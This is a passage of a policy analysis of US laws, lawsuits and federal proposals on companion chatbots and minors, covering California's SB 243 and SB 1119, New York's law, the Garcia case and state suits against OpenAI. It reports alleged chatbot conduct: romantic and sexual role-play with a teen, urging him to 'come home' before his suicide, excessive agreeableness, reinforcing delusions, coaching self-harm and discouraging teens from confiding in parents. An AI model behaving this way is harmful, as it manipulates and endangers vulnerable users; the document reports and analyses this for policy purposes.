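The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer service bots, most video game characters and simple voice assistants. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says in its analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), that general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can be companions too.

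Under SB 243, every company must have a published procedure to keep its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The company must also tell users they are talking to an AI if they could reasonably think otherwise. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

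Other duties apply only to users the company knows are minors. The company must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct.

These duties were easy to meet. Character.AI's active users averaged about two hours a day, so a typical user would never see a reminder set for three hours. Romantic role-play in text remained legal as long as the chatbot didn't tell the child to do anything explicit. The word "knows" gave companies a reason not to check ages, because a company that learned a user was 14 took on duties that rivals avoided by not checking.

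Some child-safety groups withdrew their support for SB 243 before it passed, probably because of changes to the text. An early draft on LegiPlex required regular third-party audits. BillTrack50's *CA SB243* (2025) describes a version that would have barred companies from using unpredictable rewards to encourage excessive use. The final law contains neither provision. TechNet, a technology trade group, later told the Assembly committee that lawmakers had removed the audits after companies explained the burden. Groups that wanted a stronger bill also had a tactical reason to withdraw, since lawmakers could pass a weak law and then say they had dealt with the problem.

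### AB 1064 and the veto

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote the stronger bill, AB 1064, and Common Sense Media sponsored it. It would have barred companies from offering companions to minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges, according to Tech Policy Press.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, led a coalition that asked Newsom to veto the bill. In its letter, CCIA (2025) objected to "vague and ambiguous definitions" and "unreasonable knowledge standards". According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), other critics said the bill would have required factually accurate answers, leaving companies and regulators to decide what is true. Technology companies had also been warning politicians that they might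 leave California over AI rules, according to a newspaper report carried by Magzter.

OpenAI also lobbied against the bill, according to *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025) from the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, which supported the bill. Common Sense Media, another supporter, blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

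Newsom gave a different reason for the veto. He supported the bill's aim but feared that it could amount to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors", and he said teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely. He promised to develop another bill the following year. According to Newsday, the veto came hours after he signed SB 243.

His objection had some force, whatever part the lobbying played. A language model can produce so many different answers that a determined user can usually extract some harmful ones, as researchers did with ChatGPT in most of their attempts. Read strictly, the phrase "not foreseeably capable" of harm would rule out every general chatbot. A court might have read it more leniently, but a company with millions of teenage users would have had to risk the strict reading.

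AB 1064 is therefore a poor test of whether companies want a common rule. In the earlier example, each firm would earn nothing from teenagers under a law that removed them all, so it would oppose the law unless its expected legal cost *d* exceeded 10. A company could want a rule against romantic role-play and still oppose a bill that might remove all its teenage users.

### Two ballot measures become one

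California also lets voters pass laws directly. After the veto, Common Sense Media and OpenAI backed competing ballot measures on children and AI. On 9 January 2026, they merged the two measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said the act would require age assurance, ban advertising aimed at children and give parents control over how their children use AI. It would also have targeted emotional dependence and simulated romance. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026) quotes Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, calling it "the strongest youth AI safety measure in the nation's history".

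Other advocates disagreed. In March a coalition of child-safety and civil society groups published an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, an advocacy group, found "numerous loopholes" in the measure and serious limits on enforcement. Lawmakers might have struggled to close any loopholes, because California's legislature generally cannot change a law that voters have passed unless the law allows it or voters approve the change.

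Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the measure on hold, and it never went to voters. Much of its content went into SB 1119, which Senator Steve Padilla wrote with Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill built on the measure's framework, and both supporters and opponents preferred the ordinary legislative process.

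### What SB 1119 requires

Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. It is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, whose parents thanked the legislature for passing it, according to the Office of Senator Padilla. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) has the full text.

The law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so it can cover ChatGPT as well as Replika. It replaces SB 243's "knows" test, so a company can no longer avoid its duties by not knowing that a user is a minor. Instead, the company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

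Companies will mainly rely on an age signal from the user's device. From 2027, parents who set up a phone or computer for a child can enter the child's age, and the device will send each app the user's age bracket, one of four. This single setting can apply to many products, which saves parents some of the work of finding and configuring each one. But the signal will be wrong if a parent enters the wrong age or a child borrows an adult's phone.

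For children, four settings apply by default, and only a parent can change them:

- The chatbot cannot carry memories from one conversation into the next.
- The app sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts at most one hour.
- Total chat time with one company's companion chatbots is at most two hours a day.

If the child has no linked parent account, the settings stay as they are. A teenager who wants a third hour will therefore have a reason to link accounts, because only a linked parent can allow it.

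No company loses users to a rival with a looser daily limit, but the limit applies to each company separately. A teenager could still spend two hours each on ChatGPT, Gemini and Replika in one day without breaking any rule. The limit also treats homework and companionship alike, so a 17-year-old revising for an exam will need a parent's permission to continue after two hours.

As an exception, a company may leave memory on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds if effective controls stop memory from weakening the chatbot's safeguards, for example by bringing up risky topics again. For children of any age, the chatbot may keep information it needs for their safety.

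Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions or a special understanding of the child, or encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support. The same duty covers flattering children excessively, discouraging them from taking breaks, and telling them to hide their use. Together with the default settings, these rules address all four features that make companions hard to leave.

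However, some of the designs Rauh and colleagues found in companion apps remain legal. The law prohibits asking a child to buy things to keep the relationship going, but it does not clearly prohibit relationship levels or virtual money for daily visits. Its ban on dark patterns covers only the design of the safety controls.

### Alerts, safety plans and lawsuits

If a company determines that a child is at "credible and imminent" risk of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a linked parent as soon as practicable and tell the child it is doing so, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or both. The company should not alert a parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger. This exception would cover the Youth AI Safety Institute's fictional teenager with an abusive father.

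The weakness of this duty is that it begins only once the company has recognised the threat. In most of the ChatGPT tests described earlier, no alert reached a parent. A company whose software misses a crisis does not breach the duty to alert, though it may breach other parts of the law, such as the requirement for a crisis procedure.

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children, reduce them and document both steps. It must also publish a child safety policy that describes its safeguards in general terms. The risks it must consider include severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child". Industry groups called this standard nearly impossible to apply because children differ so much. The standard could also lead companies to overlook harm that mainly affects unusually lonely or depressed teenagers, who may be most at risk.

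Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. If a company negligently failed to restrain romantic role-play with 10,000 Californian children, the penalty could reach $50 million. Because penalties grow with the number of affected children, they raise *d* most for the largest companies.

A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can also sue for damages. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. SB 243's minimum damages of $1,000 per violation do not apply to the new duties.

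| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Companies must determine ages or protect everyone as a minor |
| 1 July 2027 | Default settings, crisis duties, risk assessments and limits on chatbot behaviour |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for a state complaints system and for testing whether families can find the controls |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first independent audits of existing chatbots at large companies |
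| 1 January 2032 | Smaller companies lose their exemption from audits |

SB 1119 seems to leave a gap in protections for minors in the first half of 2027. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, apparently from 1 January, but the duties that replace them don't start until 1 July. Companies are unlikely to remove their existing reminders for those six months, and SB 243's crisis procedures for all users will still apply.

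Courts could also strike down parts of the law. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment generally protects social media platforms' choices about which posts to show. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that this protection may weaken when an AI system, not a person, makes the choice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued on similar grounds that a state may restrict a chatbot that operates on its own. A start-up group replied that the proposed ban on excessive sycophancy was too vague to follow and might violate free speech. The final wording, "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", is easier to check against a transcript but still open to dispute.

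### What changed before the vote

The bill became weaker in some ways and stricter in others over the summer. The table compares the Assembly committee's summary of the June version with the final law.

| | June 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts to linked parents | Within 12 hours, for a substantial risk of any covered harm | As soon as practicable, for imminent suicide or self-harm; a crisis line can replace them |
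| Notifications | Off at certain hours | Off unless a parent allows them |
| Romantic interest | No specific ban listed | Reasonable measures to prevent it |
| Risk assessments | Every year | Before a new or substantially changed chatbot |
| Audits | Every year | Every two years, with smaller companies exempt until 2032 |
| Families' lawsuits | Punitive damages available | No mention of punitive damages |

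An earlier version of SB 1119 would have required companies to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors. This duty of care would have let prosecutors or families challenge a dangerous design that no specific rule mentioned. Lawmakers removed it, along with punitive damages, in the last amendment, according to the bill digests published by CalMatters (2026). The Assembly held its final vote three days later, on 31 August (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026).

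OpenAI's letter asking Newsom to sign the bill is dated 28 August, the day the bill was amended (OpenAI, 2026). Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reports that Altman had tried to speak to the governor that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly, and nobody has shown that OpenAI caused the changes. Still, the dates are consistent with OpenAI withholding its support until lawmakers had limited its liability.

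### Why would a company ask for rules?

OpenAI may have supported SB 1119 because a common rule would let it restrict features without putting itself at a competitive disadvantage. The head of ChatGPT had already warned staff that the safer version appealed less to users at a time of intense competition. A law that required every company to turn off notifications for young users would remove that disadvantage.

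OpenAI had already told its models not to use romantic language with teenagers or encourage emotional dependence, so it didn't need a law for that. It had more to gain from a common rule on time limits, notifications and memory. In its letter, OpenAI praised age checks, audits and parental tools but didn't mention the one-hour and two-hour limits or the ban on notifications. It wanted more freedom on memory. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, argued that memory helps ChatGPT support learning and recognise worrying patterns. The argument is reasonable, but memory also keeps users from switching to a rival.

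Another possibility is that the law burdens OpenAI's rivals more than OpenAI. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens, with parental controls and age prediction, ten days before the final amendment. An app such as Nomi, with seven employees, would have to build much of this from scratch. The ban on romantic interest affects ChatGPT little but removes a main attraction of companion apps for teenagers. If those apps respond by excluding minors, they avoid most of the law's duties, and some of the teenagers they exclude may move to ChatGPT.

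This explanation has limits too. Google and Meta can afford to comply as easily as OpenAI, and they are more serious competitors than Nomi. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are also exempt until 2032 from the most expensive requirement, the independent audit. Even if Character.AI matched its best month all year, its revenue would be about $64 million. OpenAI will therefore have to undergo audits years before most companion apps do.

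The simplest explanation for OpenAI's support of SB 1119 is that it wanted to avoid a stricter law. It opposed AB 1064, backed its own ballot measure, then joined its main opponent's. By July 2026, New York's legislature had passed a bill that built on AB 1064, and some advocates wanted California to copy it. OpenAI endorsed SB 1119 after lawmakers dropped the general duty and punitive damages from the bill. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes the negotiation as a new approach to state rules. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that OpenAI supported three other California bills while asking Congress for national rules.

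This last explanation fits the timing best, and the cost advantage helps explain why OpenAI found many of the rules easy to accept. There is also some evidence of a collective action problem, though it is weaker. OpenAI's *d* probably rose between 2025 and 2026 as lawsuits and public anger grew, and in the earlier example a company goes from opposing a common rule to supporting it when *d* rises above 2. Internal messages about time limits or notifications would help settle the question.

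McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported for NPR that Google was helping to write state bills while pushing for loopholes. Technology companies more broadly were seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products.

In the earlier example, a firm with *d* below 6 earns more if a rule binds only its rival than if it binds both. So even a company that sincerely wants a common rule would rather be exempt from it. A company that seeks an exemption may still sincerely care about children, but lawmakers should be most careful with companies' advice on definitions. A law that restricted companion apps but exempted general assistants would send teenagers to the exempt products, some of which have played romantic roles with minors.

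OpenAI's reasons for supporting SB 1119 matter less now that the law has passed. OpenAI and every rival that admits children without a linked parent will have to turn off notifications for those children.

### New York bans more, with fewer procedures

New York had required crisis referrals and reminders every three hours since 2025 (WSHU, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law on 28 October 2026. Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed it with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before most of SB 1119. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not offer unless they have used an approved method to confirm that the user is an adult. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

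New York's law is closer to AB 1064, while California relies more on default settings, risk assessments and audits. New York sets no time limits and does not let parents switch prohibited features back on. It bans chatbots from flattering children at all, giving personal opinions or suggesting any relationship with the child, even a professional one. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told Levy (2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*) that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse reports that Gluck considers the two states' laws the most comprehensive so far. New York's law is so broad that it could be harmful in a crisis. Read literally, it stops a chatbot from using what a teenager said about their mental health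 more than twelve hours earlier, so the chatbot might have to ignore a suicidal message from the previous night. California's law avoids this problem by making an exception for safety information.

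## Lawsuits against chatbot makers

Most of California's and New York's new rules start in 2027, but families began suing chatbot companies in 2024 under existing laws on negligence, deception and defective products. A lawsuit binds only the company that loses it. Even so, a company will drop a feature without waiting for its rivals if lawsuits sufficiently raise *d*, the expected legal and reputational cost of keeping the feature.

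The legal part of *d* depends on how likely a company is to pay and how much. In the earlier example, a firm with a 20% chance of losing 20 has a *d* of 4 and keeps romantic role-play whatever its rival does. If a court ruling raises the chance to 35%, *d* becomes 7 and the firm drops the feature.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of using Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. She alleged that a character based on *Game of Thrones* had drawn him into a romantic and sexual relationship and urged him to "come home" to it shortly before he died. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) objected to "memory that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

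The companies asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the law could provide a remedy.

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* explains that this argument had plenty of precedent, because courts have regularly dismissed lawsuits that blame speech for a suicide. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), for example, a California appeals court rejected a claim that an Ozzy Osbourne song had led to a young man's death. Character.AI also argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote.

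In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", according to an account published by Middle Tennessee State University. But she accepted that Character.AI could rely on its users' First Amendment rights, so the company could have raised the free-speech defence again later.

Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product. Under product liability law, a maker can be liable for a defective design even if it took reasonable care, but courts have usually refused to treat ideas as products. Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

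That distinction is hard to apply to companion features. Notifications and memory look like design, but romantic role-play and constant agreement are harder to classify. They consist of what the chatbot writes, but its training and settings make it write that way. If other courts follow Conway, companies may face a clearer legal risk from weak age checks than from an overly affectionate chatbot.

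FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from a free-speech group, criticises the judge's First Amendment analysis as "cursory". It also notes that a company has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. Character.AI therefore faced the cost of gathering evidence, and possibly of a trial, before a higher court settled the main legal question. Such a ruling can raise *d* even if the company would eventually win.

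### Google's position and the settlement

Google said that it and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". Conway still allowed Garcia to argue that Google was a component part manufacturer, like a company that supplies a defective part for another company's car. According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, this argument relied on allegations that Google had invented and first built the underlying model and contributed technology to the app. The ruling referred to Google's alleged "considerable level of involvement", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Conway dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

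The argument could matter for AI toys, where a toymaker such as FoloToy may be small and far away while its model supplier is large and easy to sue. But Google allegedly did much more than sell access to a model to any paying customer, so a court might not extend the argument to a supplier that does only that.

Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January 2026, without disclosing the terms. No jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court decided whether its output was speech. Other judges can consider Conway's ruling but do not have to follow it. The secrecy also weakens the warning to rivals, who know that the two companies chose to settle but not how much they agreed to pay.

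### State and federal enforcement

Garcia's lawsuit also led to state investigations. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) says that Illinois and several other states began investigating Character.AI after a 2024 wrongful-death suit and found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. Texas's attorney general opened an investigation of Character.AI and 14 other companies in December 2024. In August 2025, he began investigating whether Meta and Character.AI had misleadingly presented chatbots as mental health services.

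Also in August 2025, shortly after Reuters revealed Meta's rules, 44 attorneys general wrote to about a dozen AI companies, including Google, Meta and smaller companies such as Chai and Nomi. They wished the companies success in "the race for AI dominance" but warned, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." The letter imposed no duties, but it made it harder for the companies to claim ignorance.

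In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, approve characters, test for harm to children and enforce age limits. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry. Such a study leads to a report, not a penalty, but the agency can later use what it learns in a case against a company. These studies are slow, and one that began with similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 took nearly four years to produce a report, in September 2024.

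In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. They alleged that OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable in order to win users' trust, and that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleged that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

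These suits rely on consumer protection law, so a state can win by proving that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and orders to change the product. Some also want to restrict self-improving AI models, which has little to do with how chatbots treat young users.

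The eight states suing OpenAI have less combined weight than those that sued Meta. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, and that all eight attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans except Arizona's. But OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits and one that British Columbia filed in September.

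OpenAI told Levy that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or getting things done. These figures fit the surveys, but they don't address the allegations, which concern the few who use it very differently. The company also said it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". It has a point, because ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market by the states' own account, and users could move to competitors that an order against OpenAI wouldn't cover.

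### New Mexico's judgment against Meta

The largest judgment so far that covers chatbots came in a case mainly about social media. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that the company knew it was damaging children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its services. On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million and ordered changes to the products, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

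The order's changes include a limit of 90 hours a month for under-18s, better age checks, warnings and a ban on romantic chatbots for minors. AI is therefore a small part of the order, and the $942 million total does not include a separate amount for Meta's chatbots. The order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal.

Biedscheid compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to their pollution. Pollution is the textbook externality, and a judge can make the polluter pay for it. But a court that can bind only one defendant faces the same problem as a company that holds back alone, because competitors can keep using the harmful features. Biedscheid left autoplay and infinite scroll untouched for this reason.

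Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta’s New Product Manager* (2026), objected to a judge designing products and wrote that Meta had suggested many of the changes in the order. If so, the order may mostly require changes that Meta considered cheap to make.

Investors seemed unconcerned by the $942 million judgment against Meta, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, so the judgment equaled less than six days of profit. But New Mexico has only about 0.6% of the US population. Judgments of the same size per person across the country would cost Meta about $150 billion, or two and a half years of profit.

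Twenty days after the ruling, Meta settled with 52 other attorneys general for a guaranteed $12.7 billion, less than a tenth of that sum. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes a statement by James Steyer of Common Sense Media calling this "proof that the prospect of paying real money works". Spread over ten years, however, the guaranteed payments cost Meta about eight days of profit a year. Total profit is a poor measure of deterrence, though, because a penalty only has to exceed what the harmful feature earns, and Meta has not published that figure.

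An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies with the settlement. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states seem required to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents could not use them to compare Meta with its rivals.

Even so, a lawsuit that makes a large company change its product can turn that company into a powerful supporter of a safety floor, because it then has a reason to want the same rules for everyone. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* observes that Meta's competitive disadvantage would shrink if Google and TikTok made the same changes.

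### Did lawsuits change the products?

The table sets legal events beside product changes at three companies.

| Company | Legal event | Product change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Garcia sues, October 2024 | New safety measures, October 2024 | Days |
| Character.AI | Two Texas families sue, 9 December 2024 | Separate model for teenagers announced, 12 December 2024 | 3 days |
| Character.AI | FTC orders answers, 11 September 2025 | End of open-ended chat for minors announced, 29 October 2025 | 48 days |
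| OpenAI | The Raines sue, 26 August 2025 | Parental controls, late September 2025 | About 5 weeks |
| OpenAI | Florida sues, June 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens, 18 August 2026 | About 2 months |
| Meta | New Mexico trial begins, 2 February 2026 | Suspension of AI characters for teenagers announced, 23 January 2026 | 10 days before the trial |

Legal pressure came first in every row, since New Mexico had sued Meta more than two years before the trial. Futurism reported that after the May 2025 ruling, Character.AI pointed to the safety updates it had issued since news of Garcia's suit. When it ended open-ended chat for minors, the company cited questions from regulators and recent news reports. A company's own explanation is better evidence of why it acted than the timing, although citing regulators also makes a company look better than citing losses in court.

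The short gaps are weaker evidence of the lawsuits' influence than they seem. A separate AI model takes more than three days to build, so Character.AI must have started work before the Texas families sued. Garcia's earlier suit could have prompted the work, but so could a product plan unrelated to any lawsuit.

Lawsuits have also become so common that almost any product change will follow one. With dozens of suits pending against OpenAI, ChatGPT for Teens would have followed a legal event closely in any month. OpenAI also released it while California was finishing SB 1119, which would require many of the same features. The effects of the pressures in August and September 2025 are just as hard to separate, because the Reuters report, the attorneys general's letter, the Raines' suit and the FTC's orders all came within about a month.

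Some companies released or announced romantic and sexual features after the lawsuits began. In July 2025, two months after Conway's ruling, xAI added a flirtatious animated companion called Ani to Grok. Altman announced erotic chat for adults seven weeks after the Raines sued OpenAI, though the company then held it back. Thirteen months after Garcia sued Character.AI, Rauh and colleagues found relationship levels and rewards for daily visits in companion apps. Garcia's case may have changed Character.AI a great deal, but it did not make the rest of the market drop these features.

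A stronger test would compare companies with similar products, only some of which faced lawsuits, before and after the first filing. If the sued companies changed first and the others followed only after being sued themselves, liability would be the likely cause. Internal emails that mention a lawsuit would be even stronger evidence. On the present evidence, lawsuits probably brought forward the changes at Character.AI and the parental controls at OpenAI. The dates are very weak evidence about whether lawsuits also influenced ChatGPT for Teens.

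### Late payment and uncertain causes

Garcia's case settled 15 months after filing, which is quick for a lawsuit of this kind. Character.AI still offered teenagers open-ended chat for 13 of those months. Liability can protect other children only if companies respond to the threat of a suit, and that threat was weakest when companion chatbots were new and nobody had sued.

Causation is hard to prove in a suicide case. A family generally has to show that the death would probably not have happened without the company's wrongdoing, and that the company could have foreseen the death. People who die by suicide have often had several problems at once, and a lonely teenager may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. Chat logs don't show what the teenager would have done without the chatbot. The defence can also use the logs, as OpenAI did in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit.

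If a feature does 20 worth of harm but families can prove only a fifth of it, the company's expected damages are 4, and the firm in the example would still keep the feature. Milder harms are even less likely to reach a court. Few lawyers would take the case of a teenager who gave up friends for a chatbot, even though that teenager may have lost a great deal.

This may be one reason companies have responded with crisis hotlines, parental alerts and break reminders. These measures address the cases that lead to lawsuits and reduce engagement only slightly. A less affectionate chatbot might prevent more of the everyday harm, but the company would lose users without avoiding many claims.

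### When the company has no money

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows another weakness of lawsuits, which is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Its owners may therefore ignore any damages beyond that amount. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. For example, a firm with a 50% chance of owing 14 has a *d* of 7, enough to make it drop the feature. If the firm has only 5 to lose, *d* falls to 2.5 and it keeps the feature. Character.AI had been losing millions of dollars a month, so the prospect of a huge judgment years away may have mattered less to its owners than it would have to Google's.

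Bankruptcy also pauses most private lawsuits against the company. States can usually continue cases that protect the public, but they must collect any money through the bankruptcy court. Lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid before families' claims.

The two winning bids for Character.AI's app and technology would bring in $44.7 million in cash. If ten families each had a valid claim for $10 million and no other creditor was paid, they would receive less than half of what they were owed. Insurance could add to this, and families who settled earlier may already have been paid. Families who discover the harm later will be in a worse position, because a buyer in bankruptcy usually gets the assets free of most old claims.

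The attorneys general went to the court two days after the company filed. In a notice of 14 October, they said that any sale must deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They raised child safety, age checks, characters that pose as doctors and what would happen to users' conversations. They also reserved the states' right to object later, and in November a similar coalition opposed the planned sale of user data, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

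These demands concern how the next owner should behave, not compensation for families. That is a sensible use of the states' limited influence, since a judge can attach conditions to a sale but can't make the company pay money it doesn't have. The conditions matter more because a buyer may be no easier to hold to account. Constantin reports that the only bidder disclosed before the auction was a company set up one day before Character.AI chose it.

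Families can sometimes look for a defendant with more money than the app's maker. Garcia's claim against Google was valuable partly because Google could pay a judgment that would have exhausted Character.AI's funds. If courts let more families sue the large companies behind small apps, those companies will have a reason to check what the apps do before a child is harmed. But an app that runs on a freely downloadable model may have no large company behind it.

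## Proposals for US-wide rules

A judgment against one chatbot company does not bind its rivals, and a state law such as California's SB 1119 applies only within that state. Congress could set rules for every company that serves American children. It had not done so by 30 November 2026, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) noted that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it.

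The table compares four designs for a national safety floor.

| | Ban for minors | Parental tools | Duty of care | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | GUARD Act | CHATBOT Act | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Bernstein's Brookings brief |
| Main requirement | Check every companion user's age and keep out under-18s | Parental consent, with the strictest settings by default | Reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, with published safety tests | Withdraw unsafe companions until their makers prove them safe |
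| Enforcement | US and state attorneys general | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general | Mainly courts | A regulator that can order recalls |
| Left alone | Chatbots that don't count as companions | Affection and flattery | No feature by name, so courts decide | Any harm the safety standard omits |

### A ban on companions for minors

The strictest bill is the GUARD Act, which Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025 with bipartisan support. The amended text of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as those that simulate a lasting relationship or an emotional interaction and also show persistent affection, take part in conversations where users disclose their emotions, or play a persistent character.

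The act would take effect 180 days after becoming law. On that day, companies would have to freeze every companion account until its user proved they were an adult. A typed birth date would not be enough. Users could show identification or rely on a bank, phone or app store account that they had already verified with identification. Companies could use any other "commercially reasonable" method, and would have to repeat the checks periodically.

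The US attorney general could seek up to $250,000 per violation, 50 times California's maximum for a negligent violation. If each wrongly admitted child counted as a violation, a company that admitted 10,000 children could be fined up to $2.5 billion. State attorneys general could ask courts to stop violations but could not seek these fines. The act would also create criminal fines of up to $250,000 for companies that knowingly or recklessly offer chatbots that engage minors in sexually explicit conduct or push them towards suicide or violence.

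A ban on AI companions for minors removes a company's fear of losing teenagers to a rival, because no rival can legally offer them a covered product either. But the ban's scope is unclear. Many children who use AI have discussed feelings or personal problems with it, so ChatGPT might count as a companion for some of them. A cautious company could make its assistant refuse emotional conversations with anyone who hasn't passed an age check.

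In *Inside the Race to Protect Children from AI*, Mackie (2026) points out that the bill sets no rules for how a chatbot must respond when a child expresses suicidal thoughts. This omission could be dangerous for a teenager in crisis.

Age checks may also drive away some adult users who do not want to identify themselves. A company might find it cheaper to make its chatbot less affectionate for everyone, so that the chatbot no longer counts as a companion.

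### Parental accounts

Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, introduced the *CHATBOT Act* in the U.S. Senate with two colleagues in April 2026. Under the bill's original text, a child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account, and a teenager would need a parent's consent to open an account.

Parents with a family account could limit time and memory, turn off notifications and rewards, and read every conversation. These settings would all start at the most protective level. If a parent consented to a teenager's account without creating a family account, the main settings would stay at that level.

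The Senate Commerce Committee strengthened the bill in August. It would now also require companies to make reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from showing minors obscene content or materially assisting suicide (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*). Cruz said companies would have to refer suicidal children to crisis services and notify the parent if the child had a family account (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*).

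The original text requires no age checks. A company's duties begin when it knows that a user is a minor, or when the circumstances make this reasonably clear. Under this rule, OpenAI would struggle to excuse ChatGPT's failure to switch accounts to teenage settings after testers said they were 13. A teenager who gave a false birth date and never mentioned school could still go unnoticed.

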